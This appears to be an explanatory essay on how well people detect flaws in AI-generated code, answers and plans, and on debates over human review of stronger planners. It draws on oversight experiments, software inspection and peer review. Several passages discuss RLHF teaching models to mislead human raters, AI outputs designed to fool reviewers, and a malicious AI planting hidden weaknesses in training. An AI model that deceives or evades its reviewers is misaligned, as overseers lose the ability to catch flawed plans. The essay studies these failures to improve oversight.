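# How well people detect flaws in AI-generated code, answers and plans

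## What the experiments measure and why plan review depends on it

An open agency architecture is a design for using powerful AI systems in which generating a plan, evaluating it and executing it are separate jobs. It is usually contrasted with a single agent that forms its own plans, possibly in secret, and acts on them. Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, outlined a design in which generative models answer a prompt with many different proposals, most of which are discarded, and separate critics help to choose among the rest. Other agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and schedules, while further systems monitor the results. In December 2022, the researcher davidad proposed a more mathematical version in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. In this version, AI services help people write a formal model of the world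 and of what they want from it, and a planning system searches for a policy that does well against that model. The people affected then read reports on the policy and decide together whether to deploy it. davidad has since replaced this draft with a programme called Safeguarded AI, which keeps the same separation of jobs.

The design does not limit how capable the Planner, the AI system that proposes the plan, may be. Drexler says explicitly that dividing the work among roles does not make the systems less capable, and that a model of any strength could fill any role. The protection comes from requiring somebody to choose a proposal before it has any effect. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's later restatement, leaves that choice to people, with AI systems pointing out problems and trade-offs. If those people approve a harmful plan because it looks good, the executing systems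 will carry it out. Monitoring and small steps may still stop it, so safety depends largely, but not entirely, on human evaluation. davidad doubted human evaluation from the start. Asked why the design needs formal specifications, davidad replied that the informal ways in which people judge outcomes are buggy and inconsistent, and added, "Let alone asking humans to evaluate plans!"

### How the experiments work

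Most experiments on how well people detect flaws follow the same design. The experimenters collect pieces of work for which they already know the right verdict, called the ground truth. They give each piece to a Reviewer, a person who must approve or reject it, usually within a time limit. Then they compare the Reviewer's verdicts with the ground truth.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a good example of these experiments. Reviewers had three minutes to judge an AI's answer to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), or ten minutes to judge an AI-written program, which they could run on their own test cases. The correct answers to the questions came from three to five people working without a time limit. A set of tests, 34 per problem on average, determined whether a program was correct.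 Reviewers earned more money for correct verdicts. A reviewer who was fully confident about a program received $9 if right and $1 if wrong.

The time limit is important because it prevents reviewers from checking everything the experimenters know. This simulates a person reviewing a plan that is too difficult for them to check fully.

Sometimes the experimenters plant the errors themselves. They then know where all of these seeded flaws are, which also makes the flaws useful for estimating how many natural ones remain. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) showed 12 experienced teachers an AI's scores for 12 teaching videos, after shifting some of the scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned the teachers that the AI could be wrong but did not tell them that scores had been changed. The correct scores are less certain than the results of program tests, because a single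 researcher decided them, partly with the help of the AI's own comments. However, the detection results barely changed when Dong and colleagues determined the correct scores in four other ways.

### The measures, with an example

Three rates recur in the literature. The detection rate is the share of flaws, or of flawed outputs, that reviewers catch. The false approval rate is the share of flawed outputs that reviewers accept as correct. Wen and colleagues call it the human false positive rate because they count an approval as a "positive". When detection is measured per output, the detection and false approval rates add up to 100%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that reviewers reject as flawed. In the teaching-video experiment, the experts caught 44% of the seeded flaws with a false alarm rate of 10%.

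Suppose a Planner produces 1,000 plans, of which 100 are flawed. A reviewer catches 60% of the flawed plans and rejects 10% of the sound ones, which makes 60 correct rejections and 90 mistaken ones. Of the 850 plans the reviewer approves, 40 are flawed. Review has therefore roughly halved the share of flawed plans, from 10% to 4.7%. Whether that is good enough depends on how the approved plans are used. Somebody who executes ten of them has about a 38% chance of executing at least one flawed plan.

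With b for the share of outputs that are flawed, D for the detection rate and F for the false alarm rate, the share of approved outputs that are flawed is

b(1 − D) / [b(1 − D) + (1 − b)(1 − F)].

The result depends heavily on b: with the same reviewer, it is 0.4% if one output in a hundred is flawed and 31% if half are. Experimenters often choose material with a large share of flawed outputs, because they would otherwise learn little about detection. Their detection and false alarm rates may carry over to another setting, but the share of accepted outputs that were flawed does not.

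Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is the most common summary but a poor one. The reviewer in the example is right 870 times out of 1,000, or 87%, while a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would score 90%.

The problem also occurs in real data. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on eight sets of safety-related tasks, with and without AI help, and took the most common answer among three raters as the verdict. Accuracy across all tasks hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with one kind of help and 64.5% with another. But on detailed plans for unsafe actions, which are among the most important for a safety reviewer to judge correctly, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% and 84.9% respectively. Accuracy rose on the safe plans, so people with AI help were more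 likely to approve both safe and unsafe plans.

### Discernment and leniency

Signal detection theory measures a reviewer's readiness to approve work separately from their ability to tell good work from bad. It assumes that each output seems more or less suspicious to the reviewer, and that flawed outputs seem more suspicious on average than sound ones, though the two groups overlap. The reviewer rejects any output that seems more suspicious than some threshold. The position of that threshold is called the response criterion, or bias. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' average suspiciousness, measured in standard deviations. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that at d′ = 0 the reviewer cannot distinguish the two groups at all.

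The calculation needs only the two rates from the example. If z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p lying below it, then

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate),

which is the formula in *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), a study of people looking for dangers in photographs. For the reviewer above, d′ = 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53. For the experts who judged the teaching videos it comes to about 1.13.

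Many pairs of rates give the same d′. The table shows what happens to the 1,000 outputs when reviewers have the same discernment (d′ = 1.53) but different thresholds.

| Reviewer | Sound outputs rejected | Flawed outputs caught | Outputs approved | Flawed among the approved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2% | 30% | 952 | 70 (7.4%) | 91% |
| As in the example | 10% | 60% | 850 | 40 (4.7%) | 87% |
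| Strict | 30% | 84% | 646 | 16 (2.5%) | 71% |

The lenient reviewer has the highest accuracy but lets through the most flawed work. The strict reviewer lets through the least, and also rejects 270 sound outputs. An organisation can make its reviewers stricter just by telling them to be. Raising d′ is harder because it takes better knowledge, more time or better tools.

A high detection rate can therefore come from stubbornness. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions by people who received advice from an AI. People kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted them, but they also kept their own wrong answer 66% of the time when the AI rightly contradicted them. Most of their apparent vigilance was a general habit of not changing their minds, and Berger and colleagues conclude that people discriminate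 poorly between correct and incorrect advice. A detection rate published without a false alarm rate may reflect this habit rather than an ability to spot errors.

### Overlooked and unrecognised flaws

These rates don't show why a reviewer missed a flaw. The reviewer may have overlooked it, by not examining or testing something they knew enough to recognise as a flaw, or may have looked at it and not recognised it because they lacked the knowledge. More time, a checklist or a second reader may well catch overlooked flaws, but they help much less with unrecognised ones.

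*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether reviewers who miss a security flaw can find it once they know to look for one. The researchers asked 146 people, mostly software developers, to review about 140 lines of code containing one of two flaws. One was SQL injection, a well-known weakness in which text typed by a user becomes part of a database command. The other was less familiar: the program accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense. The researchers then told the 80 reviewers who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what or where it was, and let them look again. This time, 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection found it, compared with only 7 of the 52 who had missed the other flaw.

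Those 20 people evidently had the knowledge but had not applied it. Many of them said they had been checking for ordinary bugs and needed the reminder to think about security. The 60 who missed the flaw both times are harder to classify. Some said they did not know the weakness, others blamed inattention, and some had mistaken a different, harmless-looking bug in the same code for the vulnerability. So 60 is best treated as an upper limit on how many people lacked the knowledge to recognise the flaw. The warning probably also made people more willing to report a suspected flaw, since a few of those who found the SQL injection on the second reading had noticed it on the first but were not sure enough to report it.

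Radiology has an older version of the same distinction. Kundel and Nodine tracked the eyes of radiologists searching chest X-rays for nodules. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, the radiologists' eyes never settled on the nodule in about 30% of misses. In another 25%, their eyes rested on it for less than 600 milliseconds, which Kundel and Nodine counted as a failure to pick it out from the background. In the remaining 45%, they looked for longer and still made the wrong decision. So the radiologists had looked at most of the nodules they missed. The proportions vary with the definitions. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* attributes 60–80% of errors to not noticing an abnormality and 20–40% to misunderstanding one after noticing it. These categories also match the terms used here only loosely, because a radiologist who misjudges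 a nodule usually knows what nodules look like.

The difference matters in practice when there is more than one reviewer. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, separate misses that happen at random from misses that recur whenever the same target appears in the same place. In the earlier example, the reviewer missed 40 flawed outputs. If those misses were random, a second reviewer with the same 60% detection rate would catch 24 of them and leave 16. If spotting the flaws required knowledge that neither reviewer had, the second reviewer would catch none. Dong and colleagues found a case of this kind in a video on cell division that put the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. The AI flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they didn't know enough biology to judge it.

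*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats the oversight of AI as a signal detection task with three preconditions: the relevant information must be available to the overseers, they must notice it, and they must interpret it correctly. Failures of noticing and interpreting correspond roughly to overlooked and unrecognised flaws. The first precondition fails when a plan leaves out the one fact that would have revealed the flaw, and then even an attentive expert cannot find it in the text.

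### RLHF and overreliance

Human verdicts also shape AI systems during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and then adjust the first model so that the reward model scores its outputs highly. Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities: whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time rates it as correct, and the rating the reward model predicts that person would give. Training directly raises the predicted rating, but it improves correctness only to the extent that raters can recognise it. A flaw that raters miss does not lower the model's score, and may even raise it if it makes the output more convincing.

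Overreliance means accepting an AI's wrong output because the AI produced it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that it is a behaviour, distinct from the feeling of trust, and that people seldom intend it. The opposite, underreliance, is ignoring an AI that is right. A reviewer who approves a flawed output has not necessarily overrelied on the AI, since they might have made the same mistake alone. To tell the difference, many experimenters record people's own answers before showing them the AI's output, then count how often they switch to it.

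## Three views of what the experiments predict for stronger planners

Researchers disagree about what will happen when the Planner is far more capable than the Reviewer, although they know much the same evidence. The pessimists hold that people already check AI work badly and will do worse as planners improve. The optimists attribute the failures to reviewers working in a hurry and without help, and think better tools and procedures can reduce them. The sceptics doubt that laboratory tasks provide much evidence either way about superhuman plans. These labels describe views on human checking only. Paul Christiano is an optimist in this sense, but he wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity.

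### The pessimists

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the best-known case for pessimism in *AGI Ruin* (June 2022). The argument is about what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, roughly an action large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. People can't perform one now, or they wouldn't need an AI for it, so a successful plan must use something the AI has worked out about the world that people don't know. Without that knowledge, people can't work out all the plan's consequences. Yudkowsky concludes that no such plan is "humanly checkable", and that an AI whose plans people can fully follow is much weaker than they are in that domain.

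Yudkowsky gives the example of an air conditioner. Someone from the thirteenth century could study its complete design and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on physical laws they have never heard of. A flaw in such a plan would go unrecognised. But the analogy assumes that nobody explains the physics. The same person might do much better with a patient teacher or permission to switch the machine on, and the optimists are counting on this kind of help.

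Yudkowsky also argues that people who rate AI outputs make systematic errors, and that a system trained on their ratings learns those errors. Wen and colleagues had the same worry, so they tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes more convincing. An AI that understands its own situation could also choose outputs to deceive the people inspecting them.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that people are bad at checking even the things they buy. Thorough research into any household object will usually reveal faults that the buyer never noticed but would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix these faults because buyers don't know what to look for. Wentworth expects alignment research delegated to AI to go wrong in the same way, and the argument does not require the AI to be deceptive or superhuman.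 Wentworth still gives such delegation a significant chance of success.

In the discussion below the essay, Wentworth gives a hypothetical software example. A contractor delivers a large chunk of C code, and the customer wants to know whether it does what they asked for and whether it has security holes. Mathematical verification tools can in principle answer both questions, but the customer must first state what they want in a formal language, which in practice takes at least as much work as writing the code.

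The evidence from household goods is based on impressions. Wentworth thinks the claim is testable, but that testing it would take deep research into many different products. One commenter reported the opposite experience of looking into popular products and mostly finding good features they hadn't known about.

Wentworth later applied the argument to "slop", or shoddy but plausible work. In a passage that *Anti-Slop Interventions?* quotes, Wentworth imagines a laboratory that asks an early, useful AI how to align a superintelligence. The answer looks fine at first glance, and the laboratory can't test it by building the superintelligence.

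A more recent version comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, consider research agents that are not trying to sabotage anything. Some of the agents' work consists of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why reviewers may miss more errors in AI research than in human research:

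- Training on human approval leaves behind the errors that people are least likely to catch.
- AI systems make mistakes that people wouldn't make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.
- Some correct solutions may depend on arguments that people can't follow, and people can't find the errors in those arguments either.
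- AI systems produce a lot of research quickly, which puts reviewers under pressure to hurry.

Geoffrey Irving, one of the four authors, also co-wrote the 2018 proposal for AI debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. People usually count Irving among the optimists. Bowkis and colleagues still consider such methods one of the two leading candidate solutions, but they think existing versions may not work for this sort of research.

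If the pessimists are right, experiments should find that detection rates are low on difficult work, are even lower when developers have trained the AI on human approval, and fall further as the AI becomes more capable. Current experiments could count more strongly against Wentworth's version than Yudkowsky's, because if checking is hard for refrigerators and C code, it should be hard in a laboratory too. Good results with current systems would be weak evidence against Yudkowsky, whose argument is about planners that know important things their reviewers don't.

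### The optimists

Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky appealed to ordinary research and development, where he said verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He gave little further argument, but Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gave much more in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022). Leike wrote that spectators can tell who is winning at a sport they play badly, shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and employers can judge their employees' work in a small fraction of the time it took to do.

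Leike's most quantitative example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it typically takes over 1,000 hours, while reviewing one takes about 12 hours in total. Even so, separate committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. But two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would already agree 62.5% of the time. Committees can also agree and be wrong, for example when both miss the same mistake in a proof and accept the paper.

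Leike and Wentworth both cite consumer products as evidence but draw opposite conclusions. Both may be right, because it is much easier to tell which of two phones is better than to find everything wrong with one of them. Choosing the best of several proposals, as people do in Drexler's design, is like comparing phones. Deciding whether a plan is free of serious flaws is closer to Wentworth's problem of finding everything wrong with one phone.

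Leike also appeals to computer science. NP is a class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. But NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that checking is easy in general. Wentworth thinks most real problems lie outside NP. For example, nobody buying a refrigerator can write down a test that only the best one for them would pass, given everything they care about in the long run.

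The optimists have a good answer to part of this objection, which is that reviewers don't have to judge everything. No method can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, but a customer who needs a program that stops can reject any that doesn't obviously do so. Leike likewise says that people should discard AI research they can't rigorously evaluate, and he accepts that they would then reject many sound outputs. This rule works only when reviewers know that they don't understand something, so it doesn't help with a flawed plan that seems perfectly clear.

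The optimists rely on assisted review for those plans. Finding a hidden security hole may take weeks, but a programmer can often confirm it quickly once someone points it out. In recursive reward modelling, a method Leike favours, AI assistants help people evaluate an AI's work, people evaluate the assistants in turn, and the process repeats on harder and harder tasks. In an early experiment that encouraged this hope, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could chat with an unreliable AI answered questions better than either the people or the AI alone (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Anthropic, 2022).

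Leike named two situations in which evaluation could be much harder. In the first, somebody has designed the work to fool the reviewer. A malicious AI could plant a hidden weakness in a new model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. In the second, the reviewer can't try the work out. If running a program might be dangerous, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw. Reviewers of plans are often in the second situation, since they must decide before anybody carries the plan out, and the plan may also have been designed to fool them.

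The optimists don't claim that people can check an arbitrarily strong planner. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that probably no reward is safe for an arbitrarily intelligent AI to maximise, and he has more hope for evaluation that improves as the AI does. Leike wants to build an AI that is about as good as people at alignment research and can then work on the harder problem.

Leike, now at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) of being more optimistic than ever, in large part because of progress in making current models behave well. Leike was more cautious about human checking, writing that people could still read and understand what the models produced, but that many current methods will no longer work the same way when they can't. Leike's team had also spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without making much progress. Leike thinks this needn't be fatal, because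 alignment researchers will be able to understand the work of an AI that is only about as good as they are.

Bowkis's co-author Jacob Pfau replied to Leike's post and repeated the reply in a discussion of *Scalable oversight at Resolution*. Pfau pointed out that an AI writing a new codebase makes dozens of small judgements about how to structure the code, what to plot and which patterns are worth mentioning. These judgements run through the whole project, so reviewers can't check them separately, and there are too many to check them all. If the same model does most of the research, it may also make the same subtle mistakes everywhere, with no independent group to notice them.

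In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Joe Carlsmith takes a position between the pessimists and the optimists. He is especially optimistic about research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal proofs, and hopes that a large amount of it would help people automate the remaining conceptual work.

Leike proposes deliberately making AI answers better or worse and changing only the help reviewers receive, while keeping the reviewers and the AI the same. If the optimists are right, reviewers with good help should catch more of the planted flaws without rejecting many more sound answers. The improvement should also last as planners become more capable, provided that the assistants improve too.

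### The sceptics

Most evidence on assisted review comes from an experimental design called sandwiching. As *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes it, a non-expert supervises a model capable of a task the non-expert can't do or check alone, and an expert evaluates the result. Experimenters then measure how far the non-expert's supervision falls short of the expert's. The non-expert stands in for humanity and the model for a superhuman AI.

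The sceptics question how far these results apply to stronger planners. The experiment needs experts who can recognise the flaws, so it can't measure how people handle flaws that no expert would recognise, and its results could be too optimistic. They could also be too pessimistic, because the participants may be strangers hired online, while an organisation deciding on an important plan could employ specialists for months.

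In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) apply this caution both to their own results and to the good results of Bowman and colleagues. They tested two simple kinds of AI help and found no overall advantage for either, but write that this reveals little about the general promise of scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors). The extended version, *Confirmation bias* (2025), adds that some participants may not have been very motivated and that experts judged much of the AI's guidance unhelpful. Recchia and colleagues suspect that Bowman and colleagues' participants succeeded partly by answering the questions they knew and trusting the AI on the rest, which would provide no real oversight of a much stronger AI.

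Researchers who build these tests have raised other limits. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) points out that its test, like earlier debate experiments, uses a model told to behave honestly or dishonestly, so the results depend on whether a model playing a dishonest AI resembles a real one. Trends among existing models may also not hold for superhuman ones, and a method may work only on questions whose answers somebody already knows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) tries to estimate how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows, but in settings it describes as simplified.

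Practical experience can't yet settle the matter. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production. It also reported no known research on extending human review to very large amounts of AI output.

Bowkis and colleagues share some of the sceptics' doubts. They wrote in May 2026 that researchers could reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than people, and that the methods might not work beyond that level. They still recommend experiments with non-experts and experts as a way of making progress. They also suggest giving reviewers research problems that people have already solved but that the AI never saw in training, so that only the experimenters know the right answer.

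A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem*, a November 2025 post by an Anthropic researcher, objected to this sort of scepticism. The commenter argued that current models are fairly capable and well aligned, so people can use them to monitor the next generation. If each generation is only slightly more capable than its monitors, experiments on small capability gaps are informative. This works only if each generation of monitors is trustworthy, which people still have to establish.

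The sceptics expect results to vary with the participants, the task and the kind of help, but they don't predict whether detection will be high or low. A method that worked well across many different tasks and gaps in ability would be evidence against their view.

### The questions in dispute

Experiments can help to settle five questions on which these views differ.

- How many flaws do careful reviewers miss when no AI is involved? If the answer is "a lot", Wentworth is right that checking is hard in general, but low detection in AI experiments is then weaker evidence that AI makes it harder. The optimists need trained reviewers with enough time to do much better than hurried ones.

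- Does detection fall because an AI produced the work, or because developers trained the AI on human approval? Bowkis and colleagues expect both. An optimist can accept that training makes errors more convincing to people working alone and still expect good assistants to expose them.

- Does detection fall as the work gets longer? Pfau's argument suggests that it does, because there are more small judgements to check. Leike's examples suggest that people can often judge a large piece of work without inspecting every part of it.

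- Does AI help make people better at telling good work from bad? To show this, experimenters need false alarm rates as well as detection rates. An assistant that shares the Planner's training may also share its blind spots.

- Does detection fall as the gap in ability grows? The pessimists expect it to keep falling, even if assistance slows the decline. The optimists think it can stay high if the assistants keep up with the Planner. The sceptics accept that researchers can measure the trend among existing models, but doubt that it will continue once no person can supply the right answer.

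## How many flaws careful reviewers miss in work by people

Since the 1970s, software engineers have studied how many flaws reviewers miss. Much of this research is on inspection, a formal procedure in which several people closely read a program or design before anyone relies on it. Companies have reported that inspections remove most flaws, but in controlled experiments, people working alone usually find half of the flaws or fewer.

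### Fagan's procedure

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes how IBM inspected its software. A moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, leads a team of about four people, including the program's designer, the programmer who wrote the code and a tester. Each member first studies the material alone, with a checklist and a ranking of the errors that recent inspections found most often. The team then meets, and one member paraphrases the work aloud, covering every piece of logic at least once. The others interrupt when they see an error. The team records it without discussing how to fix it, because Fagan thought a team works best with a single objective. After the meeting, whoever produced the material corrects the errors, and the moderator checks the corrections. If the corrections change more than 5% of the material, the team inspects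 all of it again.

Fagan suggested that reviewers study code alone at 125 lines an hour, then inspect it together at 150 lines an hour. He also suggested limiting each session to two hours, because teams find fewer errors as they tire. At these rates, four people spend a combined 60 hours or slightly less reviewing a thousand lines, not counting time to fix errors.

Fagan's best-known result comes from a program of 4,439 statements at the insurance company Aetna. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, and the developers' own testing found another 8. The final acceptance test and six months of use revealed no more, so inspections had found 82% of the known errors. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) lists similar claims from other companies, including 93% for a program at IBM and 70% for a project at the computer manufacturer Bull. Inspections are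 commonly said to remove between 50% and 90% of flaws.

### What the experiments found

*Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques* (Lott and Rombach, 1996) describes several experiments in which the researchers knew the flaws in advance. In one, from 1978, Glenford Myers gave 59 professionals a program of 63 statements that contained 15 flaws. Thirty-two of them tested it by running it, half with access to the code and half without. The other 27 formed teams of three, who read the code separately and then met for up to 90 minutes. On average, the individuals and teams found about a third of the flaws, and none of the three methods was clearly better.

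The testers had no time limit, and Myers had told them to continue until they believed they had found every flaw, so they stopped with most of the flaws still in the program. They had mostly tried ordinary inputs and had overlooked many failures that their own tests displayed. Two years earlier, William Hetzel had seen the same thing with 39 students and professionals, who noticed only about half of the failures their tests produced. These results weaken the argument that poor detection is partly due to hurry, because extra time helps only if reviewers know there is more to find.

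Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, ran a larger experiment with 42 students and 32 professionals from NASA and one of its contractors. The professionals had ten years' experience on average. Each of them checked three short programs, using a different method for each:

- In functional testing, they chose test inputs by studying the program's specification, without seeing the code.
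- In structural testing, they read the code and chose inputs that would make every statement run at least once.
- In code reading, they never ran the program. They worked out what each small piece did, combined these descriptions until they had one for the whole program, and compared it with the specification.

The professionals found the most flaws by reading code. Their detection rate was 16 percentage points higher with reading than the average for the two kinds of testing, even though the researchers had given the readers code without explanatory comments. The students showed no such advantage, and in Hetzel's experiment readers had done worse than testers. According to Lott and Rombach, the professionals found only about half of the flaws across the three methods.

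The result for code reading is encouraging for people who approve plans, because they usually can't run a plan before approving it. When Basili and Selby asked people what share of the flaws they had found, the code readers also gave the most accurate estimates, and the functional testers gave the least accurate. But the code readers had a written specification that they could treat as correct, and a reviewer of a plan may have nothing comparable. This is the difficulty Wentworth raised about the customer and the C code.

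Security flaws are no easier to find. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. No developer found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report problems. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, a reminder helped many reviewers find an SQL injection but few find the less familiar flaw, which suggests that inattention and missing knowledge both contribute to results like these.

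### Why companies report higher figures

The company figures and the experimental ones measure different things. Fagan's 82% is the share of errors caught by inspections, out of those that somebody eventually found. If the Aetna program had contained another 20 errors per thousand statements that neither testing nor six months of use revealed, inspections would have caught 58% of the total. Experimenters who plant flaws can count the planted ones that everybody misses, but they may not know about every natural flaw in their material.

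Companies also usually report the combined result of a team, often from two rounds of inspection, one for the design and one for the code, while experiments often report what one person found in one sitting. Experiments with teams of professionals produce results closer to those that companies report. In *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999) had 60 developers at Bosch Telecom read parts of the company's own software, with no time limit. A colleague had inserted flaws typical of those that testing usually finds. Pairs found between 58% and 78% of the known flaws on average, depending on the reading method and the group, which is well within the range that companies claim.

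It is also hard to decide what counts as a flaw. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) followed 88 inspections over 18 months at Lucent Technologies, where developers were building a compiler. Of the issues recorded in the inspection meetings, 22% required no change, 60% concerned only readability or coding style, and 18% were true defects. Of the issues that individual reviewers noted before the meetings, only 13% were true defects. Counting every recorded issue as a flaw can therefore make inspections look much more productive than they are.

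The savings companies report are even less certain. Porter and colleagues point out that several companies assumed every flaw an inspection caught would otherwise have reached customers, although testing would have caught some of them. A figure such as 82% is therefore little guide to how many flaws remain, though none of this shows that inspections are a waste of time.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

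Reviewers can estimate how many flaws remain in two ways. The first is to plant some. Suppose somebody adds S flaws to a piece of work, and reviewers find s of them along with n natural ones. If natural flaws are as hard to find as seeded ones, the reviewers have found the same share of both, so the total number of natural flaws is about

S × n / s.

Porter and colleagues describe an experiment by John Knight and Ann Myers in which 14 graduate students inspected a program of more than 4,000 lines and found 30 of its 45 seeded flaws. The students also raised 115 other issues, of which about 26 seemed to affect how the program ran. If all 26 were real flaws, the formula gives 45 × 26 / 30 = 39 natural flaws, which leaves 13 undiscovered.

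The weakness of this method is that it assumes seeded flaws are as hard to find as real ones. People tend to seed flaws that they can think of, and reviewers are likely to think of them too. If the seeded flaws are easier to find, reviewers catch a larger share of them than of the real flaws, and the estimate of how many real flaws they missed is too low.

The second method, capture–recapture, requires no planting. Biologists use it to count animals, by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch already have marks. In a review, two people work separately and then compare their lists. If the first finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂ and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

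n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second reviewer has found half of the flaws the first one found. If the second reviewer also found half of all the flaws, the total is 20. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so both missed about 4.

This works only if the second reviewer is no more likely to find the flaws the first reviewer found than the flaws the first missed. Suppose the work also contains 10 flaws that neither reviewer has the knowledge to recognise. Neither reviewer would list them, so the estimate would still be 20. But the true total would be 30, and 14 flaws would remain instead of 4.

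Milder differences in difficulty also distort the estimate. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two reviewers' average chances of finding a flaw, and c for the covariance of their chances across flaws, which is positive when the same flaws are hard for both. With a large number of flaws, the estimate is about

true total × p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + c).

In the table, the work always contains 20 flaws and each reviewer finds 10 on average. Only the pattern of what they find changes.

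| What the reviewers find hard | Flaws both find, on average | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Every flaw is equally hard | 5 | 20 |
| Ten flaws are easy for both (90%), ten are hard for both (10%) | 8.2 | 12 |
| Each finds easy (90%) the ten flaws that the other finds hard (10%) | 1.8 | 56 |

In the second row, the reviewers find mostly the same flaws and conclude that few are left. Together they have found about 12, almost exactly the estimated total, but 8 more remain. In the third row, the reviewers have different specialities and the estimate is far too high. Porter and colleagues ran into the third row's problem at Lucent. They had planned to use capture–recapture but gave it up, partly because reviewers often found entirely different defects. With no overlap, m is zero and the formula gives no estimate.

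Separate teams of reviewers can miss many of the same flaws. In a study that Porter and colleagues describe, nine teams of three graduate students inspected a requirements document (a description of what a piece of software should do) with 99 seeded flaws. The average team found 35% of the flaws, and no flaw was found by all nine teams. Together, the teams found 78%. They would have found about 98% if each team had independently had a 35% chance of finding each flaw.

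The Bosch developers were less likely to all miss the same flaws. With the better of two reading methods, the pairs together found every known flaw in three of the six pieces of software and all but one in each of the other three. When one pair missed a flaw, another pair with similar training had usually found it. The software was also their employer's own, so it was more familiar to them than a superhuman AI's plan would be to its reviewers.

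### Research papers and spreadsheets

Reviewers of scientific papers do no better than programmers. In an experiment reported in *JAMA* in 1998, Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* was about to publish, added weaknesses in eight areas, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the eight on average. Neither hiding the authors' identities from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a difference.

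Sara Schroter and colleagues followed this up in 2008 with *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* They sent 607 reviewers three papers in turn, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some received training in between, but it had only a small effect.

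The reviewers probably noticed more errors than these numbers show. A referee who finds two fatal errors has enough to recommend rejection and little reason to list the other seven. A reviewer who must approve or reject a plan is in the same position, so the share of bad plans that reviewers reject may be much higher than the share of flaws they find. Still, the reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. Fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection noticed that the trial had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, a flaw that could invalidate the whole paper.

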